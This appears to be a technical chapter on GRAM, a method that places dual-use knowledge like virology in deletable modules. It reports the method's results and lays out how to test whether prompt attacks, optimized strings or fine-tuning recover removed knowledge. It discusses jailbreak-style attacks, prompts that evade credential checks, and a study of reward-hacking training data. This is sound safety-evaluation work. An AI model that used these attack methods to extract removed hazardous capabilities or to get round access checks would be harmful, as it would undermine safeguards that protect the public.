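NULLs can remove a set of books, but a developer worried about virology has to remove a whole subject, including what thousands of papers have in common. Roland and colleagues, most of them at AE Studio and two at Anthropic, built gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose and published the method in July 2026. The running example of the deadline stories is based on GRAM. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

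The experiments measured prediction loss and recovery through fine-tuning. None of them, including those in the appendices, used adversarial, few-shot or open-book prompts, so the evidence on what a prompt could recover is indirect.

### A core and one module per subject

As in the story model, each MLP layer adds up the outputs of the modules that are switched on. The core module is large and always on, and each subject has its own small module. The attention layers and embeddings train along with the core and remain in use whichever modules the developer deletes.

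When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the paper, while the core learns from it only with probability *p*. In the strictest version, *p* is 0, so the core is frozen on all dual-use text.

Training on general text always updates the core. With a second probability, it also switches on and updates one random module, so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.

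### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report most results as compute ratios. A model's compute ratio on a subject is

CR = (training steps the baseline needed to reach the model's loss) / (steps in the baseline's whole training run),

where the baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 1 matches the finished baseline. The filtered model that predicted deadline stories as well as the full model did after 65% of its training had a ratio of 0.65.

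To find the number of steps, the researchers fit a curve to the baseline's loss during training:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. If s₀ is small enough to ignore, the compute ratio is approximately (baseline loss / model loss)^(1/α).

As an invented example, suppose that α is 0.1 and that the final loss on virology papers is 2.50 for the baseline and 2.70 for the ablated model. The ablated model's loss is only 8% higher, but the ratio is (2.50/2.70)¹⁰, or about 0.46. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A ratio of 0.46 therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost more than half of its virology knowledge. The ratio is most informative when compared with a filtered model's.

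### Competence against isolation

A higher *p* lets the core learn more from the dual-use text. This helps users who are allowed to access the subject, but it also leaves more of that knowledge in the model after the module is removed. Roland and colleagues measured this effect using the children's stories. The table compares the compute ratios with those of the filtered models.

| Model | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
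|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, *p* = 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, *p* = 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, *p* = 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

With *p* = 1, the ablated model predicted the removed topics clearly better than the filtered models did, so its core had probably learned a good deal about them. This version would leave the most for a prompt to recover. With *p* = 0.3, the ablated model no longer outperformed the filtered models on those topics.

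With *p* = 0, the ratio on removed topics was 0.69, well below that of the filtered models. The GRAM model can hardly know less about a topic than a model that never saw it. Its general stories were also worse, so some of the low score probably reflects a weaker model. When a prompt fails to recover a capability, a tester could likewise mistake a weaker model for thorough removal.

The second probability can cause similar damage. When a random module was on for every general story, the core came to depend on having a module on. Its ratio on general stories fell to 0.79 with all modules off.

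### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four smaller datasets had about 40 million tokens each: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. The general data included arXiv papers processed in the same way as those on the dual-use subjects, so that learning what a paper looks like would not count as an effect of the modules.

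Here *p* was 0.5, and the training program sampled the dual-use text three or four times as often as its share of the data. By this calculation, the core learned from about one and a half passes through the virology papers, compared with one for the baseline. Isolation must therefore have depended largely on the module learning what the core would otherwise have learned, similar to the absorption seen with gradient routing.

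To test whether the removed knowledge was only hidden, the researchers fine-tuned every model on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each removed subject (about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of the subject's training text). They trained for up to 200 passes over this sample and recorded the lowest loss on held-out text. They call the resulting compute ratio "elicited forget performance".

For comparison, they applied a post-hoc unlearning method called MaxEnt to the baseline. It trains the model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on forget text, which means maximising the entropy

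H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where y runs over all possible next tokens. A second term keeps the model's predictions good on retain text. Like NPO, MaxEnt changes what the model outputs and does not require it to lose the underlying knowledge.

Roland and colleagues give these averages over five configurations, one with every module off and four with a single module on. "LoRA" is a model trained only on general data, with a separate LoRA adapter for each subject.

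| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Before fine-tuning, MaxEnt appeared to remove the most knowledge. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens then brought it most of the way back to the baseline, so most of the knowledge must have still been in the model. GRAM recovered far less.

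The ablated GRAM model still recovered by 0.087, slightly more than the 0.048 for filtering. The final ratios differ by more than their margins of error, so the model may have kept some knowledge, or it may have learned faster. The difference is small, and a prompt would normally contain much less text than this sample. The models could read only 1,024 tokens at a time, the length of one of the sample's 512 sequences.

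The ratios behind these averages differ widely between subjects. With only the virology module on, the GRAM model's ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. LoRA, whose core had never trained on these subjects, had ratios of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72. Most of what a model needs to predict a cybersecurity paper therefore seems to come from general text. Predicting Lisp depends much more on having trained on Lisp, which makes it a better subject for detecting a recovery.

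### Larger models

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, with more training data for the larger ones. The developer kept virology in each case, and the ratios in the table are for the other three subjects.

| Weights | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering after fine-tuning | GRAM after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 1.051 | 1.089 |
| 200 million | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.787 | 0.843 |
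| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.579 | 0.613 |
| 2 billion | 0.427 | 0.434 | 0.474 | 0.502 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.449 | 0.448 |

Larger models fell further behind the baseline on removed subjects, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering across model sizes. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while large models learn more that is specific to a subject.

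The fall in the last two columns doesn't mean that larger models are harder to teach, because the fine-tuning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew. The sample was more than a fifth of each subject's text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a fixed amount of data does recover a smaller share of a larger baseline's knowledge.

The trend also doesn't guarantee that prompts will work less well on larger models. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Larger models also tend to make better use of examples and passages in a prompt. At 5 billion weights, the gap between GRAM and filtering closes after fine-tuning, but this result comes from a single run with a changed training procedure, so it is weak evidence that residual knowledge disappears at that size.

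### Missing labels and the reference model

All these results are for training data in which every dual-use document has a label. In another experiment, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data and trained models with 400 million weights. GRAM used the core and all four modules to predict unlabelled text, and trained them all on it. For filtering, the researchers treated unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered model trained on about half of the dual-use material.

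With all modules off, GRAM's ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76 and filtering's did not change. The filtered model had probably learned so much from the unlabelled documents that the small fine-tuning sample added nothing. So an unchanged score after an attack can mean that the model's knowledge was already accessible before the attack.

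A leaky filtered model is therefore a poor reference. Suppose a prompt raises the ablated GRAM model's ratio from 0.60 to 0.85. A tester who compared it with this filtered model would find its ratio no higher and might conclude that no knowledge remained. But the filtered model was trained on around 10 million tokens about each subject, so the comparison would show only that the GRAM model did no better than a model trained on the material.

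The reference model's training data must be completely filtered, even if the isolated model was trained with some labels missing. Roland and colleagues could do this because they had removed the labels themselves. In a real dataset, the filter would also miss the unlabeled documents. A stricter filter that discards more harmless text could reduce the problem, but the reference would then match the isolated model less closely in other respects.

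GRAM's 0.60 probably includes some leakage too, since a fully filtered model of the same size had a ratio of 0.50 on three of the four subjects in the scaling experiment. For the test with missing labels, the researchers shrank the modules from 10% to 1.25% of the size of the baseline's MLP, so they did not test exactly the same design as in the main experiment. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss documents that look unlike the rest of the subject.

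### Plain story prompts

The researchers came closest to a prompt test when they had their story models continue two story openings, one about aliens and one about a deadline. In the first, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound. The baseline model continued with a spaceship landing in the backyard. With the alien module off, the GRAM model wrote about tiny robots in the fields, and the filtered model also wrote about a robot.

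In the other opening, a boy had only ten minutes left before a fireworks show. With the deadline module on, the story continued the countdown. With it off, the GRAM model wrote coherently about fireworks but dropped the time pressure set up in the prompt. This is weak evidence that mentioning a theme once may not restore the model's ability to write about it. But the researchers published only one random continuation for each configuration, and they took the openings from ordinary stories in the dataset rather than searching for prompts that would bring the topic back.

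A related method, GRAFT, from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), has also been tested with prompts, though on behaviour rather than knowledge. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating. They used GRAFT to confine what the models learned from these examples to added weights, then deleted those weights. When a prompt described the unwanted behaviour, at most 0.2% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. The questions were unrelated to the training task, so the result concerns a side effect of training on reward hacking, not whether a prompt could bring back the cheating itself.

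### Why prediction loss cannot settle the matter

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with its subject. In three sample sentences, Roland and colleagues found that turning off a module mainly worsened predictions of technical terms, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence on herpes, and hardly changed predictions of other words.

Suppose a passage of 100 tokens contains five technical terms, and ablation lowers the probability the model assigns to each from 0.5 to 0.05. The average loss rises by 5 × log(10) / 100, or about 0.115. The loss would rise by the same amount in a model that assigned every token an 11% lower probability, but that model may not have lost any facts. It could still answer a well-chosen question that the ablated model might not.

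Conversely, a model may predict papers on a subject fairly well and still fail at a task such as planning an experiment, which requires many correct steps. The loss is also measured on ordinary papers, without any prompt chosen to bring out the knowledge, so it can't show how much better the model would do with five solved examples or an optimized string.

Jin and colleagues tested their removable experts with questions. Removing the added experts from one model lowered its score on hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%. As a control, they removed the same number of original experts at random, and the score stayed at about 78.9%. The loss of biology knowledge therefore came from removing those particular experts rather than from removing so many weights. GRAM has no comparable result on a task.

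The GRAM models would be hard to test with such questions because nobody has trained them to follow instructions. A model without that training may respond to a question by writing another question, so its failure to answer reveals little about what it knows. A few solved examples could raise its score just by showing it the format. Many attacks on chatbots, such as role play or claims of authority, work by overcoming a refusal, and these models have not learned to refuse. Optimized strings and text completion would be more suitable, though small models with a short context would do poorly at many tasks even with the relevant module on.

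Instruction tuning would make better tests possible, but it could also change what they measure. When Jin and colleagues tuned the Intern-S2 model with its added experts in place and then removed them, it scored 55.0% on biology, up from 29.6% before tuning, even though the instructions contained no life-science material. Roland and colleagues have not tested how tuning affects GRAM and list it as future work. The results of a prompt test on an untuned model would therefore not apply to the chatbot a company eventually offers.

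### Sixteen configurations

Each of the four modules can be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Each subject is missing from eight of them, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 cases in which someone could try to recover a missing subject with a prompt.

Tests need to cover configurations with other modules on, as well as the one with every module off, because a prompt that fails with only the core active might succeed when another module is on. For example, the cybersecurity module could supply programming knowledge that makes up for missing Lisp knowledge. The modules' knowledge can also overlap when some labels are missing, because they then train on unlabelled text from each other's subjects.

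The training runs with full labels never had more than one module on at a time, so 11 of the 16 configurations were new to the model. Roland and colleagues tested one of these, with all four modules on. The model still did well on the retained subjects, but its ratio on general text was 0.902, compared with 0.960 when only the virology module was on, so the modules interfere with one another slightly. Their published results for this model cover six configurations.

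The right reference also depends on the configuration. Among the filtered story models, training on "Bygone Eras" raised the ratio on "Cultural Traditions" from 0.844 to 0.885, presumably because the two topics share material. A GRAM model with the "Bygone Eras" module on and the "Cultural Traditions" module off should therefore be compared with a reference that was also trained on "Bygone Eras". Sixteen configurations would need sixteen filtered models, and GRAM's main attraction is that it avoids training them. A developer could limit the work by testing only the configurations it plans to offer.

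### Attacks on the weights and failures of the switch

If the company keeps the virology module on its servers for vetted laboratories, a member of the public could obtain virology answers in two ways. A prompt might elicit them from the core and the modules that are on, or the software that sets the switches might turn on the virology module for the wrong person, perhaps because of a stolen account or a configuration error. The second case is a serious security failure, but it isn't evidence that isolation failed.

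A tester can distinguish residual knowledge from a module left partly on by deleting the virology module from the file before the attack. Setting the module's switch to zero should give the same output as deleting it, but only if the value is exactly zero. Roland and colleagues let the switch take any value from 0 to 1, and the capability rose steadily with the value, while performance on general text did not change. A switch left slightly above zero would therefore look just like residual knowledge.

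In the published design, the operator sets the switches and a prompt cannot change them. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes an alternative that nobody has yet tested. The model would activate its own virology module when a question needed it, and an external program would detect the activation and check whether the user had the right credentials, such as a biosafety certificate. An attacker could try to word the question so that the module stayed off and the check never ran. Wybitul argues that this would fail because the model could not use the module's knowledge to answer.

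That argument depends on nearly complete isolation. A prompt could elicit any virology knowledge left in the core without activating the module, and so without triggering the check.

Credentials also don't stop a user from pasting in information. In the comments on a forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge from their prompts. The reply was that data filtering has the same weakness, that supplying millions of tokens of virology would be costly, and that the developer of a closed model could monitor what users put in. A developer that publishes the weights can't monitor inputs, even if it deletes the module first.

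## How to test whether a prompt recovers an isolated capability

Published tests of isolated capabilities each cover only part of whether a prompt can recover them. Ghosal and colleagues tried one kind of prompt attack on NULLs, and the SGTM and GRAM experiments included none. A fuller test would put the same questions to an ablated model and to a model that never learned the subject, first without and then with prompt attacks, and compare how much each model improves. Research on unlearning and on the statistics of model evaluation already provides most of what such a test needs.

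### A harmless subject and a defined attacker

Suppose a developer has isolated knowledge of lichens in one module and deleted that module. Lichens are a good test subject because the answers are harmless, so testers can freely share their questions and the models' replies. A model should also be unable to learn the subject from other text. Judging by the GRAM results, Lisp code would meet this condition, but cybersecurity papers would not.

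The model should learn about lichens during pre-training, along with everything else. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the information came from a later fine-tuning phase, as it does in TOFU. Testers could also mix articles about invented lichen species into the pre-training data, because they can remove every trace of those species from the reference model's data, which is hard to do for a real subject.

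Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A test needs a narrower definition, such as the ability to answer short factual questions about lichens when the answers appear in the forget set but not in the retain set.

The tester also has to decide what the attacker can access and know, and how many queries or search steps they can use. The attacker may only be able to send prompts and read replies, as in the tests by Rybak and colleagues, or may also have the model's weights, which a GCG search needs. The limit on queries or search steps should be the same for every model, whichever attacker the tester chooses.

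### The four models

| Model | How to make it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Keep every module | How much knowledge there was to remove |
| Ablated | Delete the lichen module | What a prompt can still bring out |
| Filtered reference | Train the same design without any lichen text | What the same attack achieves with nothing to recover |
| Matched ablation | Delete an unrelated part of equal size from the intact model | What the damage from deletion does by itself |

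The test also needs to include attacks on the intact model, because a good prompt can raise a model's score even when none of its capabilities have been isolated. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, the best prompt attack raised the original Llama model's score on hazardous biology from 0.70 to 0.75.

For the matched ablation, the tester could delete the module for another subject, such as mosses. This removes a similar number of weights but leaves the knowledge of lichens in place. If the lichen score falls as far as it does when the lichen module is deleted, the questions are measuring general damage. Jin and colleagues ran a similar control by deleting randomly chosen experts. Two parts of equal size can differ in importance, so the tester should check that both deletions reduce general performance by about the same amount.

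The reference model should match the others in everything except the missing subject. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had the same architecture as the unfiltered one and were trained on the same number of tokens, which required repeating a small part of their smaller dataset. For the Weak Filter, the researchers also replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text similar. Without that step, a reference model might be worse at processing scientific text in general and gain less from a prompt. The ablated model's larger gain could then look like residual knowledge.

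Poor general ability can also make removal look robust. Che and colleagues tested TAR, a method that trains a model to withstand fine-tuning. Under the strongest tampering attack, the TAR model scored only 0.36 on hazardous biology, while the models from every other method scored at least 0.57. But its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could hardly hold a conversation about anything. When Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the robustness of various metrics in *OpenUnlearning*, they excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general utility.

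Prompt attacks depend mostly on a model's ability to use its context, so the tester should also give the ablated and reference models few-shot and open-book tasks on mosses. If one model does better, an earlier checkpoint of that model may be a fairer match for the other.

### Separate questions for tuning and scoring

An attacker who optimizes a prompt on the test questions can put the answers into the prompt. Deeb and Roger avoid this by giving the attacker some of the removed facts and testing on others that can't be guessed from those. Fine-tuning on the given facts still recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. Che and colleagues similarly set aside 64 biology questions for optimizing prompts.

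For the lichen test, the facts should go into four separate sets:

- solved examples for few-shot prompts
- questions for optimizing the attacks
- questions for choosing the best version of each attack
- questions for the final score

The third set matters because the highest score among many prompts is partly due to luck. Suppose a tester tries ten useless prompts on 800 questions and keeps the one that scores highest. If the model's true accuracy is 30% and the errors are independent, that prompt will look about 2.5 points better than it is.

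The split should be by fact, not just by wording. Even then, a model's accuracy can rise without any knowledge of the subject. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, though facts about one invented person can't be used to work out facts about another. The questions evidently contained patterns that indicated the right option. A filtered reference model could learn the same patterns, so comparing its gain with the tested model's should remove most of their effect.

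Testers may want to discard questions that a model can answer by inference from other subjects, and they can use the reference model to identify those questions. They then need a second reference model for scoring. The first one got every remaining question wrong, so its score with the plain prompt is zero by construction, and any change to the prompt can only raise it.

### The prompts and their controls

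Each kind of prompt needs a control that resembles it but lacks the feature under test.

| Prompt | Control |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased question | The original question after an unrelated passage |
| Solved lichen questions | Solved questions on another subject |
| Passage that contains the answer | Lichen passage of the same length without the answer |
| Optimized string | Random string of the same length |
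| Prompts refined by another model | As many rewrites without feedback |

The control for optimized strings matters because meaningless Hindi text recovered much of the knowledge in one of the unlearned models that Jang and colleagues tested.

Paraphrases have to leave the content of the question unchanged. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, used three rewrites of each question. The model that wrote them was told not to add new facts, answers or answer choices, and not to change the task. A separate condition put the same irrelevant news text before every question, to test whether any preceding text would affect the reply.

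Several attacks of the same type provide less evidence than their number suggests. Across Che and colleagues' 65 unlearned models, the success of any two prompt attacks correlated at 0.78 to 0.97. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in all 11 attacks, including the tampering ones. It is therefore better to use a few attacks that work differently, such as a gradient search, a hand-written prompt and a search by another model, than many variants of GCG.

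Tampering attacks can help estimate what an undiscovered prompt might do. Che and colleagues predicted the worst result that held-out prompts would produce, and adding tampering results raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. *TamperBench* provides a standard set of tampering attacks and has applied nine of them to 21 models with public weights.

Models that reason before they answer need to be tested with reasoning both on and off. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share increased. The experiment concerned behaviour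 rather than missing knowledge, but reasoning could hide residual knowledge in a similar way. Reasoning could also help a model derive a fact it never learned.

### Scoring the answers

The result of a test can depend on how the tester reads the model's answer. Feng and colleagues used an optimized prefix on an unlearned model and scored its answers to hazardous biology questions in two ways. Accuracy was 53.9% when they counted the most probable answer letter and 26.3% when the model had to write its answer.

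The answer format can change which unlearning method looks better. In another experiment, they searched for short suffixes that would make the original model and its unlearned versions answer correctly. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, unlearning made little difference. When it had to write out the answer, NPO tended to raise the success rate above the original model's. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, also found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning because it ignores what the model generates.

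The lichen test should therefore score both multiple-choice and freely written answers. A cloze score would also guard against shortcuts in the multiple-choice questions.

Testers can check a metric on models whose knowledge is already known. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with TOFU's forget set and 30 without it, then calculated how often a randomly chosen model from the first group would outscore one from the second. A metric that can't distinguish the groups gives 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly gives 1. ROUGE reached 0.79, and the truth ratio reached 0.95. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the test on a model that processes images. Two measures of word overlap, BLEU and ROUGE-L, came out best overall when robustness was included, although ROUGE had been among the weaker metrics overall in the earlier study. A metric that works well on one task therefore may not work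 well on another, such as testing knowledge of lichens.

### Checking that each attack can succeed

An attack's failure on the ablated model is informative only if the attack can recover knowledge from a model that still has it. A good check is to run it on a copy of the intact model that has unlearned lichens through NPO, since NPO often leaves knowledge that a prompt can recover. The intact model itself is a poor check because it answers the questions without an attack. If a prompt with five solved examples also fails on the NPO copy, its failure on the ablated model means little.

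Such a copy probably contains far more knowledge than an ablated model, so it shows only that the attack can detect a large amount of remaining knowledge. Kaplan measured the sensitivity of a behavioural test by creating changes of known size, with the harmful share ranging from none to all. For lichens, a tester could train a series of models in which a known fraction of the lichen articles also updates the shared weights. In GRAM, the tester would only need to change the probability *p*.

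Suppose a few-shot attack detects leftover knowledge when the shared weights have learned from 10% of the articles, but not when they have learned from 2%. If the attack then fails on the ablated model, that would be evidence against leftover knowledge at the 10% level, but almost no evidence about the 2% level.

Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The equivalent here is comparing two filtered models trained from different random weights and with the data in a different order. If an attack raises one model's score 3 points more than the other's, a 3-point difference between the ablated model and a reference is no evidence of residual knowledge. Roland and colleagues ran each method in their story experiment with three random seeds, which would be a reasonable minimum here.

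### The comparison formula

Let A₀ be the ablated model's score on plain questions and A₁ its score under an attack. Let R₀ and R₁ be the corresponding scores of the filtered reference model. The excess gain is

E = (A₁ − A₀) − (R₁ − R₀).

Subtracting the reference model's gain removes what the attack can do without any knowledge from the forget set.

As an invented example, suppose that both models answer 800 lichen questions with four options each. The ablated model rises from 30% to 45% under attack, and the reference rises from 29% to 43%. Then

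E = (45 − 30) − (43 − 29) = 15 − 14 = 1 percentage point.

A gain of 15 points looks like a serious failure of the removal, but a model that had never read about lichens gained 14.

The remaining point could easily be chance. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the variance of one score is p(1 − p)/n. If the four scores are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error of E is

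√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.29 × 0.71 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 800] ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about −5.6 to +7.6 points.

Zero is well inside this interval, so the result does not show residual knowledge, but it doesn't rule it out either. If the intact model scores 70% on the same questions, its advantage over the reference is 41 points, and an excess of 7.6 points would be almost a fifth of that. The test is too imprecise to distinguish clean removal from a substantial leak. Reducing the standard error to 1 point under the same assumptions would require about 9,100 questions.

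The excess gain can also mislead when the two models score differently on plain questions. Suppose deletion has damaged the ablated model so much that it scores only 22% on them, and the attack raises it to 43%, the same as the reference under attack. The excess is then 7 points, but the ablated model shows no more knowledge under attack than one never trained on lichens, so the attack may only have repaired how it answers. An ablated model that scores 40% on plain questions may instead have a small excess because its residual knowledge was already visible. The tester therefore also has to check A₀ − R₀ and A₁ − R₁. The matched ablation helps with the first case because it shows how much the same prompt improves a damaged model that still has the knowledge.

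### Narrowing the error

The four scores are not independent, since they all come from the same questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends analysing the difference in scores on each question instead of comparing averages. A question that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other, so subtracting the scores removes this shared difficulty from the error.

For question i, the tester computes

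dᵢ = (aᵢ₁ − aᵢ₀) − (rᵢ₁ − rᵢ₀),

where each term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of the dᵢ is still E, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √800. Suppose that dᵢ is +1 on 204 questions, −1 on 196 and 0 on the other 400. The average is again 1 point, but the standard error is now 2.5 points, and the interval runs from −3.9 to +5.9.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing their scores question by question typically halves the variance of the difference between the two models' overall scores. Averaging several answers to each question can reduce it further, because much of the remaining noise comes from the model answering differently each time. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, using both techniques reduced the smallest statistically significant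 difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

On multiple-choice questions, the tester can score the model by the probability it assigns to the correct option, instead of marking a sampled answer right or wrong. This removes the randomness of sampling without having to ask each question several times.

Extra paraphrases add less precision than extra questions. Kaplan used six paraphrases of most questions but treated each question as the independent unit, because a model that knows one version will probably know the others. The same applies to several questions about one article. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as one that ignored the grouping. If the 800 lichen questions were 200 facts in four wordings each, the correct standard error could be up to twice what the formula for independent questions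 gives.

None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. Testing with many questions allows a precise comparison of one ablated model with one reference model, but telling whether the difference comes from the training method requires more training runs.

### Tuning each attack separately

A string optimized on the ablated model may exploit that model's quirks and have little effect on the reference model. In the invented example, such a string might raise the reference model only from 29% to 35%, giving an excess gain of 9 points. A string optimized on the reference model would have raised it to 43%, reducing the excess gain to 1 point. Each model therefore needs its own search, with the same number of steps and the same freedom to adjust settings.

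An attack tuned on one model can be a poor guide to the weak points of another. Gupta and colleagues attacked four models that had unlearned the same authors from the same starting point, and compared the leakage scores on 320 matching combinations of question and attack type. The correlations between models ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. The prompts were not identical across models, because the attacker revised the unsuccessful ones.

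The search should also suit the removal method. For an ablated model, it could try strings in different positions or start from ordinary text about lichens. The reference model should get the same variants, even if nobody expects them to work.

Trying each finished string on the other model is still worthwhile. If a string optimized on the reference model works equally well on the ablated model, it probably relies on something both models can use, such as general knowledge or a clue in the answer options.

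### Keeping answers out of the prompt

Feng and colleagues calculate that the 100-token prefix Łucki and colleagues optimized against RMU could contain the answers to many questions, although researchers often assume that a single string cannot. Specifying the right choice among four options takes 2 bits, so doing this for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,430 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits.

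The prefix had enough capacity to hold the answers, but that doesn't show that it contained them. The search used only six questions and had no direct access to the answers to the others. Feng and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the answers could have reached the prefix. They trained a small Llama model on the whole biology test until it overfitted, then used that model and seven questions to optimize a prefix. Putting this prefix before questions raised the original Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

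They attribute the rise to information that the prompt injected. But the original Llama still had its biology knowledge, so the prefix may also have helped it use that knowledge or changed its preference for certain answer letters. Testing the prefix on a filtered model could separate these explanations. If the prefix raised that model's accuracy by as much, the gain could not have depended on stored knowledge of the subject.

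For the lichen test, therefore, no model used in the search should have trained on the scoring questions. The string's position also matters. Che and colleagues placed one type of optimized string between the question and its answer options, because a search with access to the options might copy them into the string.

When another model writes the prompts, it should receive only the question and a score for the reply. REBEL's published trace shows that an attacking model that can see the answer may reveal it even when told not to. A tester should also search every successful prompt for the answer and its synonyms, then have someone who doesn't know which model the prompt worked on look for hints. Open-book passages are exempt from these checks because they contain the answer on purpose, but they need a separate score.

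### When there is no clean reference model

Retraining a large model without the forget set is often too expensive. Shankar and colleagues call it infeasible for modern language models, so most unlearning studies use indirect measures. Testers can use several substitutes, but none is as good as retraining.

Testers can train an ablated model and a filtered model at a much smaller size. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, so testing a small pair can reveal a flaw in the method, but not how well a larger model would use a long prompt.

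Another option is a sham target. The tester writes questions about invented lichen species and marks one answer to each as "correct", then optimizes the attack on some of the questions and scores it on the rest. There is no knowledge to recover, so any gain comes from the format, clues or the prompt itself. That gain can replace R₁ − R₀ in the formula. However, the real and invented questions have to be equally hard to guess, which is difficult to guarantee.

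Fine-tuning on related but harmless text is a quick additional check. Che and colleagues trained their unlearned models for one step on 64 excerpts from biology papers outside the forget set. The score on hazardous biology rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. A similar jump in lichen scores after one step on texts about mosses would be strong evidence of suppression.

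If fine-tuning recovers little, prompts will probably not do much better. In the same study, the better of two types of fine-tuning attack equalled or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. It also equalled or beat private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of 65. Because of the exceptions, fine-tuning does not give a guaranteed upper limit on what prompts can recover. The study also tested only models derived from one Llama model.

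If the filter on the reference model's training data missed some of the target material, as in GRAM's test with missing labels, the excess can understate residual knowledge. Suppose 5 of the 14 points the reference gained in the invented example came from lichen articles that the filter missed. A clean reference would have gained only 9 points, so the excess would be 6 points instead of 1. A clearly positive excess is therefore still good evidence of residual knowledge, but an excess near zero is much weaker evidence of removal.

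To look for such a leak, the tester can train another reference model with a stricter filter and run the attack again. If the score under attack stays the same, the original filter probably missed little that mattered. If the score falls, the stricter filter may have removed either leaked lichen articles or related knowledge that the model could use to infer the answers. Questions about the invented species can help distinguish these explanations, because the tester knows exactly which documents mention those species.

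## How to report the results

An isolated capability can look secure or easy to recover in the same model, depending on how many prompts the tester tried, how they scored the replies and which attacks they left out of the published results. Readers often can't check these choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published test results for AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the publisher had omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result, so readers couldn't compare it with anyone else's.

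### What to disclose

Reports of recovery tests need more detail than reports of ordinary benchmarks, because the result also depends on what the attacker could do. For the model with the deleted lichen module, a reader would need the following details.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, any instruction tuning, and whether input or output filters were on |
| Part removed | Which weights the developer deleted, whether they are gone from the file, and any training afterwards |
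| Attacker's access | Text only, output probabilities, gradients or weights, and whether the attacker could see the answers |
| Attack budget | Queries, optimization steps, candidates per step, solved examples, and tokens in the prompt |
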